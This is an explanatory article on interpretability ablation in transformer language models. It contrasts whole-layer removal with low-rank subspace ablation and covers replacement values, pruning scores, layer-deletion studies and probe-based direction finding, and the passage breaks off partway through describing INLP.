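# Low-rank subspace ablation and whole-layer removal in transformers

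## Layers, directions and ablation

In interpretability research, ablation means disabling part of a neural network and measuring how its behaviour changes. Researchers use it on transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models, to find out which parts an ability depends on. They can remove a whole layer, one of the few dozen blocks that a transformer runs in sequence. They can also remove a low-rank subspace, which consists of a few of the thousands of directions along which the network's internal vectors vary, and leave everything else in place. Both operations let researchers measure the resulting damage, but they differ in kind as well as size, partly because of how a transformer passes information from layer to layer.

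### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of d numbers. Every layer then computes a further vector for each token and adds it to the running total. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far:

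x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the stream on entering layer l, and f_l(x_l) is the layer's write, the vector it adds.

Each layer updates the stream in two steps, first through attention and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes. The attention heads run in parallel, each bringing information from other token positions to the current one, and the layer adds the sum of their outputs to the stream. The MLP then takes the updated stream at each position separately, projects it into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back to d numbers and adds that to the stream. Because the MLP's input already contains the attention output, switching off a layer's attention also changes what its MLP writes. Most models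 rescale the stream before each part uses it, so removing something from the stream also changes the scale at which the next part receives the rest.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, we can skip a layer by setting f_l(x_l) to zero, which lets x_l pass through unchanged. Trained models often perform only modestly worse when this is done. For the same reason, what layer 3 wrote is still in the stream at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads cancel earlier writes by adding their negative.

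### Directions, subspaces and projectors

The stream has no preferred axes. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. Any single number in the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A direction is a vector u of length one, and the dot product of u and x measures how much of x lies along u. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them.

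Suppose k unit vectors at right angles to each other span a subspace and form the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = UU^T keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the rest.

For an example in three dimensions, let x = (3, 1, 2) and let the subspace be the single direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The dot product of x and u is 4/√2, and multiplying u by it gives Px = (2, 2, 0). The remainder is (I − P)x = (1, −1, 2), whose dot product with u is zero, so nothing along u is left. Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second direction makes the subspace rank 2. Now Px = (2, 2, 2) and the remainder is (1, −1, 0). The first removal changed two of the three entries while deleting only one dimension, and neither removal simply set entries to zero.

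### Many properties in one layer

All of this is useful only if models store properties as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to expect that they do. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template outputs more when the match is closer, so simple computations naturally produce graded amounts along a direction. Second, the next layer begins with a linear operation, which can pick out a direction in one step but could not do the same for a property encoded nonlinearly. Third, directions may let a model generalise from fewer examples, since whatever it learns about a direction applies wherever that direction appears. The classic supporting example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

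A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if slight overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call the use of this extra room superposition, and they demonstrated it in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlaps cause interference. In a regular pentagon, a feature with strength 1 registers as 0.31 along each of its neighbours, which remains as error unless the network filters it out.

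Real language models can hardly avoid superposition, since they have to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open models. They also explain that it causes less interference in larger models because the squared overlap between packed vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension of the space. At d = 4,096, a typical overlap is about 1/64, so deleting one direction removes very little of any one unrelated feature. Related features can lie much closer together, so this estimate does not apply to them.

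A single model component can also have several functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split the weight matrices of attention heads and MLPs into sums of rank-one maps. They then learned a mask that kept as few of these maps as possible while holding the model's predictions close to the original. In one of their tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete a sentence like "When Anna and Tom got to the shop, Anna handed the bag to" with "Tom". Earlier work had treated certain heads as units that only copy the right name. Ahmad and colleagues found several overlapping subfunctions inside such heads, along separate directions, though only a few of the directions mattered for the task and some were hard to interpret. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) report in *Talking Heads* that models write features into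 low-rank subspaces which later layers read, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2. Removing a whole head, and especially a whole layer, is therefore likely to remove several functions at once.

### What to put in the gap

Later layers still take a vector from an ablated part as input, so every ablation needs a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zeros. As García-Carrasco and colleagues note, this is equivalent to deleting the component if it writes to the residual stream, and whole-layer removal is zero ablation of everything the layer writes. Mean ablation uses a constant, the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input drawn at random. When researchers choose the other input deliberately, for instance the same sentence with different names, they call this counterfactual ablation. Resample and counterfactual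 ablation are both forms of activation patching.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero, mean and resampled replacement values delete different information. Zero is an arbitrary point and can push a model's activations far from those that occurred in training. Mean and resampled values delete only what varies across the reference set. For example, if every reference prompt is an English question, the mean retains the information that marks the text as an English question.

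The same choice arises in subspace ablation. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) project around a mean μ taken from neutral text, replacing the stream h at the chosen layer with μ + (I − P)(h − μ). In the three-dimensional example, with the rank-1 subspace and μ = (1, 1, 1), the result is (2, 0, 2), whereas plain projection gave (1, −1, 2). The amount along u now equals its average instead of zero.

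*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows how much the choice of replacement matters by distinguishing two ways it can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in states it never met in training. A classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the model should answer 50–50, and the resulting loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measures what the information was worth. If the replacement comes from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite, which reflects the spoofing rather than the value of the information.

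Optimal ablation tries to isolate the damage caused by losing a component's information. It replaces the component's output with a constant, chosen by gradient descent to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, averaged over the task. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so if zeros do more damage than the best constant, the excess cannot come from lost information. Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2-small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn.

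| Replacement value | Average damage per component (KL divergence) | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, roughly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation measures for the median component comes from the zeros. The rank correlations show that the methods also rank components differently, so rescaling would not fix the problem. Optimal ablation may still leave some spoofing where no neutral constant exists, and Li and Janson concede that a fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the model was not using for the task. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without the component, which may be much better than how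 it performs when the component is just removed.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a part of a model tests whether that part is necessary, while keeping it and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. For a subspace, the second test replaces I − P with P, so that h becomes μ + P(h − μ). Kean and Boix-Adsera run both tests on the same subspace, which is useful because the results can differ. If two heads each supply the same fact, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. A representation of the words in an argument is necessary for a model to judge whether the argument is valid, but it is not sufficient.

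Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. In the retention test, the earlier layers have already processed the input, and the later layers run as usual. A subspace that passes at layer 22 therefore carries enough information for the remaining layers to finish the task, but the test does not show that the subspace performs the task itself.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest way to measure an ablation's effect is to compare accuracy on a target task, which tests the ability under study, with accuracy on control tasks that the ablation should leave unaffected. An ablation is selective to the extent that it harms the target more than the controls. Drops in percentage points are misleading when tasks or models start from different accuracies, so it helps to use the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the intact model's accuracy above chance. A relative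 drop of 0 means no loss of accuracy, and 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. On a test of multi-step deduction with two possible answers, Kean and Boix-Adsera recorded an intact accuracy of 73.6% for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and 98.9% for Gemma-4-12B. A loss of 11.8 points would be a relative drop of one half for Qwen and about one quarter for Gemma.

Accuracy does not change when an ablation leaves the model's top answer the same. Perplexity is more sensitive. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next tokens, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among ten tokens. KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, without using the actual next token. For intact probabilities p and ablated probabilities q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens.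 If an ablation changes the probabilities of two answers from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, accuracy stays the same, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.23.

Ablation can improve perplexity, but KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so it increases with any change to the output distribution, even one that improves predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note on a one-layer transformer, shows why both kinds of measure may be useful. It uses an estimate of KL divergence to score how much each connection between interpretable units affects the output distribution, and separately measures whether removing the connection raises or lowers the prediction loss. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing this connection slightly improves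 the model, and the note attributes such connections to superposition.

### Two dimensions out of 4,096

In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and d = 4,096, Kean and Boix-Adsera work with a rank-2 subspace at layer 22. Two dimensions out of 4,096 are about 0.05%. That figure counts dimensions and says little about importance, since an optimisation procedure picked these two for their bearing on one task. Written as updates, with zero as the replacement value, the two removals look like this:

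- Whole-layer removal: x_{l+1} = x_l
- Subspace ablation after the layer: x_{l+1} = (I − P)(x_l + f_l(x_l))

Removing the layer deletes everything its attention and MLP add to the residual stream, in every dimension and at every token, but keeps what earlier layers added. Subspace ablation keeps the layer's output in 4,094 dimensions, but in the other two it deletes both that output and what earlier layers added.

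## What happens when a whole layer is removed

Removing layer l deletes more than the layer's own write, f_l(x_l). It also changes the input of every later layer, and therefore what those layers write. Let x'_k be the stream that enters layer k in the ablated model. At the end of the network, the ablated stream differs from the intact one by

x'_end − x_end = −f_l(x_l) + Σ_{k>l} [f_k(x'_k) − f_k(x_k)]

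The first term is the missing write, and the sum collects the changes in later writes. The sum can easily be larger than the first term. For example, if the stream is (3, 1, 2), the first layer adds (0, 0, 1), and the second layer adds (2, 0, 0) only when the third entry is above 2.5, then the intact result is (5, 1, 3). Without the first layer, the third entry stays at 2, the second layer adds nothing, and the result is (3, 1, 2). Most of the difference, (2, 0, 1), comes from the second layer, which was not removed. Later writes can also change in the opposite direction and make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair.

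Like any zero ablation, skipping a layer can also give later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that a layer's average output may be far from zero, and that the rest of the network may have learned to rely on this average as a constant offset. Skipping the layer removes both the offset and the part of the layer's output that depends on the input.

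Researchers can also remove half a layer. If A is the attention part and M the MLP, the layer's output is x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)). Removing attention leaves x + M(x), and removing the MLP leaves x + A(x). In a few model families, such as Pythia, both parts receive the same input, so the output is x + A(x) + M(x) and removing one part does not change the other's output in that layer.

### Why most layers can go

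Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, a trained map that turns the stream at any depth into a prediction of the next token. They use it to support the view that transformers work iteratively, with each layer slightly refining a running guess held in the stream. On this view, the model should usually be able to do without any one layer's refinement. In a deletion test in the same paper, they found that only the first layer was crucial.

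In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this more widely. They deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. But deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and spread the predictions thinly over many tokens. The last layers were also sensitive, though less consistently. In the middle layers, swapping neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little.

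If a model keeps 95% of its top predictions after losing a layer, and the changes are independent, a 100-token answer would stay the same word for word only 0.6% of the time. Many changes are harmless synonyms, but the others can add up over a long answer, so a model can look almost intact on next-token prediction and still fail at tasks that require one.

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream. If each layer were a linear map F, two layers in sequence would compute

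(I + F_2)(I + F_1)x = x + F_1x + F_2x + F_2F_1x

With two linear residual layers, the output is a sum over four paths, one for each choice of which layers to pass through. Deleting layer 1 leaves two of the four, x + F_2x. With n layers there are 2^n paths, and deleting any single layer leaves half. Veit, Wilber and Belongie made this argument about image networks in 2016, describing them as ensembles of relatively shallow networks. Real layers are nonlinear, so the paths do not separate this cleanly. But Lad and colleagues think that training builds shallow sub-networks that work in parallel and often support the same output. If so, losing one weakens the prediction without reversing it.

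The ensemble account alone doesn't explain the effect of removing the first layer, since half of the paths skip that layer too. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. In their view, it converts the token's vector from the embedding's coordinates into those that the rest of the network uses, so the paths that skip it carry a signal that later layers cannot process.

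Lad and colleagues also propose that the layers fall into four stages, and they looked for evidence of these in five model families of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first stage, detokenization, the model assembles words and names from their pieces. Attention in early layers concentrates on nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the parts of long words such as "refurbishments" at their last token. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model works out meanings in context. Linear probes that judge whether a word like "bank" has the same sense in two sentences do best in the middle layers, but their accuracy stays below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the third stage, prediction ensembling, which begins around the midpoint, neurons that promote particular next tokens become common and the running prediction narrows. In the last stage, residual sharpening,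 neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. Running a block of five late layers twice made the final predictions more confident, which is consistent with those layers sharpening the output.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and Lad and colleagues accept that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that several stages may overlap within one layer. They presented the stages as a framework in a June 2025 draft, but as a hypothesis in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year. The deletion results do not depend on this hypothesis.

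### Scores for choosing layers

Removing each layer of a 32-layer model in turn takes 32 runs. Testing every combination of eight removed layers would take more than ten million, so people who want a smaller model use a score to choose which layers to remove.

The most common score is Block Influence, from the pruning method ShortGPT. It is 1 − cos(x_l, x_{l+1}), averaged over tokens. A layer with a low score barely changes the stream's direction, so it is a candidate for removal. In the three-dimensional example above, the first layer changed (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 3). The cosine of these vectors is 0.981, so the layer scores only 0.019, even though the next layer's entire write depended on that change. Any write at right angles to the stream and one twentieth as long gives a cosine of 0.9988, whatever information it carries.

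A second score comes from Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*. They run the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with a small disturbance added to the starting vectors. Let x_l be the stream at layer l in the normal run, and e_l the difference between the two runs' streams at that layer. The relative error is V_l = ‖e_l‖²/‖x_l‖², and the contraction factor is ρ_l = V_{l+1}/V_l. If a layer makes the stream twice as long and the difference 1.5 times as long, then ρ = (1.5/2)² ≈ 0.56, so the disturbance has shrunk relative to the stream. Basu and colleagues remove the layers whose ρ is closest to 1, which come closest to neither damping nor amplifying the disturbance. As they acknowledge, such a layer could still transform the stream thoroughly while leaving the relative error unchanged.

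They tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers and a perplexity of 5.47 on their test text. Removing a single layer raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers they could test. An increase of 0.5 means that the model gives the actual next token about 8% less probability than before, on (geometric) average. Removing layer 12 raised perplexity the least, by 0.22, and that layer also had the ρ closest to 1. Removing layer 0 or layer 1 was again catastrophic.

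Removing several layers at once raises perplexity much more than removing one, as seen below. Accuracy is the average over four multiple-choice benchmarks, on which random guessing would average 37.5%.

| Layers removed from LLaMA-2-7B | Chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.47 | 72.3% |
| 24, 26, 27, 28 | Block Influence | 8.77 | 68.2% |
| 10, 12, 13, 30 | Contraction factor | 8.63 | 65.1% |
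| 21, 23–29 | Block Influence | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| 7, 9–14, 30 | Contraction factor | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | Equal blend of both | 14.2 | 60.0% |

The two scores select completely different layers. Removing the deep layers that Block Influence tends to select preserves slightly more accuracy, while removing the middle layers that the contraction factor tends to select gives better perplexity. Basu and colleagues used only 300 questions per benchmark, so the small differences in accuracy mean little.

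Neither score is a good predictor of how much removing a single layer harms the model. The distance of ρ from 1 had a rank correlation with that harm of 0.46 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.12 in Mistral-7B, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The relative size of the layer's write had a higher correlation in Mistral-7B, 0.48. Block Influence had no significant correlation in either model. Still, choosing layers at random is worse. Removing four randomly chosen layers from Mistral-7B gave perplexities between 8.7 and 134.7 across three trials, compared with 8.2 when Block Influence chose the four layers.

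Robot control gives a particularly clear example of a misleading similarity score. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPruner*, skipped each layer of three such models and measured how far the movements changed. In the model StarVLA, the representations before and after layer 6 have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) similarity of 0.9986, the highest of any layer, so a similarity ranking would delete that layer first. Skipping it changed the movements greatly, and deleting it brought the robot's success rate below 90%. CKA measures whether inputs that lie close together before the layer also lie close together after it, whereas cosine similarity compares individual vectors. Both measures share a weakness, because they weight changes by their size in the stream and ignore how later layers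 use them.

Lin and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. The effect of skipping a layer on the movements depended mainly on how much the disturbance grew or shrank before it reached the part of the network that outputs actions. The disturbance's initial size explained little beyond that. Choosing layers by their measured effect on movements also worked better than choosing them by CKA, at least when they removed many. With eight layers removed from OpenVLA-OFT, success on long tasks was 72% using measured effects and 44% using CKA. However, CKA allowed one more layer to be removed before success on those tasks fell below 90%.

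### Abilities that one missing layer can break

A layer can matter for particular tasks even if removing it raises perplexity by less than 0.5. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text require arithmetic or a closing bracket.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each ablated model on GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), the programming benchmark HumanEval+, and news summarisation. Some layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing certain others caused sharp drops in mathematics and programming, while summaries mostly held up. The positions of these critical layers varied between models and between tasks.

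The ablated models' scores may fall partly because they can no longer write coherently at length, but this does not seem to explain every drop. Removing layer 2 from Qwen led to both repetitive text and lower scores. Around the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, however, the text remained largely fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not fall.

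Removing a layer caused basic errors in arithmetic and code. When asked how many eggs a farmer's hens lay in a week, one ablated model correctly set up the calculation as 32 hens times 6 eggs times 7 days, but then computed 32 × 6 as 364. To isolate this kind of failure, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer, so errors could not build up over a long answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still substantially reduced accuracy. In programming tasks, removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses.

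The experiment shows that a layer can be nearly redundant for one task and essential for another, which a single importance score per layer cannot capture. It does not show that Qwen tracks parentheses in layer 23, because that layer may only pass on or prepare something that other layers need.

Retraining recovers some of the lost ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then trained the models on answers that the intact versions had written. On classification benchmarks, Llama regained about 90% of its original performance, but on tasks that require writing out a solution, it regained only 63%. Even when they retrained all of Llama's remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, accuracy rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

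### Attention, MLPs and hybrid models

Removing attention lowers accuracy much less than removing MLPs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing this as a reason to leave MLPs alone. In that study, removing the attention part from eight layers of Mistral-7B lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 53.4%. For a LLaMA model, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 68.1% without the attention parts and to 61.9% without the MLPs. However, layers chosen using scores like Block Influence are mostly late ones, and earlier attention may already have brought most of the needed information to the right token by then, so these figures do not mean that attention is unimportant.

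Stable accuracy can hide other changes. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention parts, one after another, from five models and tested them on eight datasets. Even where accuracy held, the models' confidence often became a worse guide to whether they were right, and standard methods for identifying which input words had led to an answer often became less reliable. After losing a single attention part, Llama-2 improved from 62.3% to 78.0% at judging whether film reviews were positive, but its accuracy on another set of film reviews hardly changed. The removal more likely shifted a bias in how the model answered that particular prompt than improved its understanding of film reviews in general.

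Hybrid models replace some of the attention with mechanisms that carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers that use one such mechanism, linear attention, and 6 that use ordinary attention. Skipping a layer in this model also removes its MLP. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, every layer contains attention and a state space model (SSM) side by side, so they could set either one's output to zero and keep the rest of the layer. Effect sizes are therefore comparable within each model but not between the two.

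| Removed throughout the model | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: nothing | 7.6 | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5: 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5: 6 attention layers | 625 | 21.4% |
| Falcon-H1: nothing | 5.6 | 56.8% |
| Falcon-H1: all SSM parts | 295 | 22.4% |
| Falcon-H1: all attention parts | 17.7 | 22.8% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. All four removals reduce accuracy to about that level, so MMLU can't show which does more damage. Perplexity still differs between them, and by that measure both models depend more on the newer mechanism. In Qwen3.5, however, removing the newer mechanism affects 18 layers, while removing the older one affects only 6.

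The effect of removing a component depends at least as much on its position as on its type. Removing the SSM parts from the first third of Falcon-H1 reduced its MMLU score to 25.5%, while removing them from the last third left it at 53.8%. Mathematics follows a different pattern from MMLU. With attention removed from the middle third, the model solved none of the 50 GSM8K problems but still scored 44.1% on MMLU.

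Borobia and colleagues also ran matched random controls, removing 6 randomly chosen layers from Qwen3.5 in each of five trials. In four of the trials, perplexity averaged 350, lower than when the 6 attention layers were removed. The other trial removed the first layer (layer 0) and reached 204,370, which raised the overall average to 41,154, about 66 times the perplexity from removing the attention layers. That average makes the attention layers seem unusually dispensable, even though removing them did more damage than a typical random removal. The same problem affects their finding that a hybrid tolerates random removals far better than an ordinary transformer of similar size, because with so few trials the result depends heavily on whether the first layer was among those drawn.

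### Sudden collapse

When researchers keep removing layers, accuracy on multiple-choice tests often stays fairly level at first, then drops to near chance within a few steps. To find out why, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, repeatedly removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, recomputing the scores after each removal. At each step, they applied the model's final output matrix to the stream at every depth to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Their decision margin is the score of the correct option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one, so a positive margin means the model would answer correctly.

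In intact models, the margin on the science questions of ARC-Challenge stays negative for many layers and then jumps above zero, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the jump the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. Their procedure removed Decisive Phase layers first, with little effect on accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when the procedure began removing Silent Phase layers, and the margin then stayed negative through to the output. The collapse came earliest in Qwen3-4B, which has few layers after its jump.

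Similarity measures again did not reflect the damage. With half the layers removed and accuracy at chance, CKA still showed close similarity between the residual streams of the pruned and intact models. The final layer of the pruned Llama3-8B was most similar to layer 24 of the intact model. When Shi and colleagues compared only the token at which the model selects its answer, the final layer was most similar to layer 9.

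Their single-layer tests support a narrower claim than the one they make, that the Silent Phase is fragile because it prepares the decision. Llama3-8B averaged 68.7% accuracy over seven benchmarks without layer 17, just before the jump, and 75.9% without layer 19, just after it. But without layer 16, also in the Silent Phase, it averaged 74.8%, which was higher than without layer 18. The loss from removing layer 17 was also limited to some of the benchmarks. On yes-or-no reading questions, the model did as well without layer 17 as without layer 19.

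Basu and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B are harder to reconcile with the theory. Seven of the eight layers that they removed by contraction factor come before layer 19, and all eight that they removed by Block Influence come after it. The first model's accuracy was 58.3% and the second's was 59.9%, and the first had the better perplexity. If cutting into the Silent Phase caused collapse, the first model should have failed and the second should have survived. The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the conflict. Another possibility is that collapse depends on the total number of layers left. Shi and colleagues' procedure removes layers from the Silent Phase only after the model has lost most of its other spare layers.

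### What layer removal offers in practice

Despite these difficulties, layer removal has some advantages as a first test. Researchers don't need to choose a concept in advance or collect labelled examples of it. They can use any task that can be scored, and testing every layer of a 32-layer model takes 33 evaluations, including one on the intact model. The layer scores need even less computation. The contraction factor takes two passes through the network, and Lin and colleagues used 24 inputs to measure each layer's effect on robot movements.

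Removing layers also makes a model faster, provided the layers are deleted from memory and not just skipped. Basu and colleagues compared layer removal with a method that sets half of all weights to zero. The zeros are scattered through the matrices, and ordinary graphics processors still multiply by them. That method retained more of LLaMA-2-7B's ability, with a perplexity of 6.94 and an accuracy of 69.0%, but the model ran at 0.96 times its original speed. Deleting four layers gave 1.22 times the original speed, and no other pruning method they tested produced any gain. The 1.22 figure is doubtful, because removing an eighth of the layers should speed a model up by at most about 1.14 times. On Mistral-7B, two ways of choosing four layers gave speeds of 1.06 and 0.73 times the original, although both leave 28 layers of identical shape. Timing noise probably accounts for much of these discrepancies.

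With retraining, the savings can be far larger on a narrow task. Lin and colleagues cut OpenVLA-OFT from 32 layers to 4 for one set of object-handling tasks. Its success rate fell from 98.2% to 92.6%, and the time per decision fell from 102 to 41 milliseconds. On another set of tasks, they compared two choices of eight layers. The success rates were 85.8% and 13.8% immediately after deletion, but 91.6% and 92.8% after the same retraining, a difference within the margin of error. The success rate right after deletion was therefore a poor guide to how well the shortened model could perform after retraining.

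## Finding a few directions and removing them from the activations

Researchers have to find a subspace before they can remove it, whereas they can remove a layer without knowing what it does. Different methods can give almost perpendicular directions for the same property. The main methods also differ in their inputs and outputs. K is the number of classes, for example 2 for true and false statements.

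| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Activations labelled with two classes | One direction |
| Probe weights | Labelled activations | Up to K − 1 directions |
| Principal components | Activations, or their average for each class | As many directions as the researcher keeps |
| Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) | Labelled activations and a number of rounds | For two classes, one direction per round |
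| LEACE | Labelled activations | An edit that removes at most K − 1 dimensions |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Pairs of inputs and a hypothesis about a variable the model computes | A subspace of chosen rank |
| Direct optimisation | Task prompts and a rank | A subspace of that rank |

### Replacing with zero or with the mean

As described earlier, researchers can replace the part of an activation h inside the subspace with zero (plain ablation) or with its average, taken from the mean activation m (mean-preserving ablation):

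- Plain: h → (I − P)h
- Mean-preserving: h → m + (I − P)(h − m) = (I − P)h + Pm

The two results differ only by the constant Pm, so both delete the same information about the input, but they move the activations by different amounts. In a two-dimensional example, true statements give the activations (5, 3) and (3, 1), and false ones give (3, 3) and (1, 1). The mean of all four is (3, 2). If the subspace is the first axis, plain ablation changes the first entries from 5, 3, 3 and 1 to 0, an average squared change of 11. Mean-preserving ablation changes them all to 3, an average squared change of 2, which is the smallest any constant can give.

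Later layers may rely on the constant part of the activation along a direction, just as they may rely on a whole layer's average output. Belrose and colleagues explain that zeroing a direction that hardly varies between inputs can therefore raise the loss and make the direction look informative.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on single units rather than directions. In models such as Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. In the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to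 the mean. A mean can be a value that a network rarely produces, while zero may be common in networks whose units are often inactive.

### Class means and probe weights

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's. In the example, the averages are (4, 2) for true statements and (2, 2) for false ones, so the difference is (2, 0), which lies along the first axis. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that such directions classify statements roughly as accurately as those found by logistic regression, and influence the model's outputs more.

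A probe trained on the same four activations finds a different direction, (1, −1)/√2. The first entry minus the second is 2 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones, so the probe classifies all four correctly. The first entry alone can't do this, since one true and one false statement both have a 3 there. The activations also vary along (1, 1) for some reason unrelated to truth, and this variation doesn't affect the probe because its direction is perpendicular to (1, 1). The probe's direction is the best one for classifying the statements, but it is 45° away from the first axis, along which the average true and false activations differ. After mean-preserving ablation of the probe's direction, the two averages still differ, and a new probe classifies three of the four statements correctly.

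The gap can be much wider in a language model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a probe fitted by ordinary least squares that predicted its target almost perfectly on new data, although changing the activations along its direction did not affect the model's behaviour. Least-squares directions were 85–90° from the DAS directions, while another probe came within 26–29°. Least squares can give a large weight to a component that barely varies if it correlates with the target, and the model may not use that component. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which shifts the probe towards components that vary more. With two classes, a very strong penalty turns the ridge direction into the difference of class means.

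A probe for K classes has K rows of weights. Adding the same vector to every row leaves its predictions unchanged, so at most K − 1 dimensions affect them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ablates all of these dimensions and compares the damage with that from ablating random subspaces of the same rank. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes only the component along the first singular vector w of the weight matrix, the direction to which the probe is most sensitive. It replaces the activation h with h − α(w·h)w, where an α between 0 and 1 removes part of the component. The edited activations go straight to the output matrix, so the experiment cannot detect any effect that depends on later layers.

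### Erasing until no linear probe works

INLP, from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deals with what a first probe leaves behind by repeating the process:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
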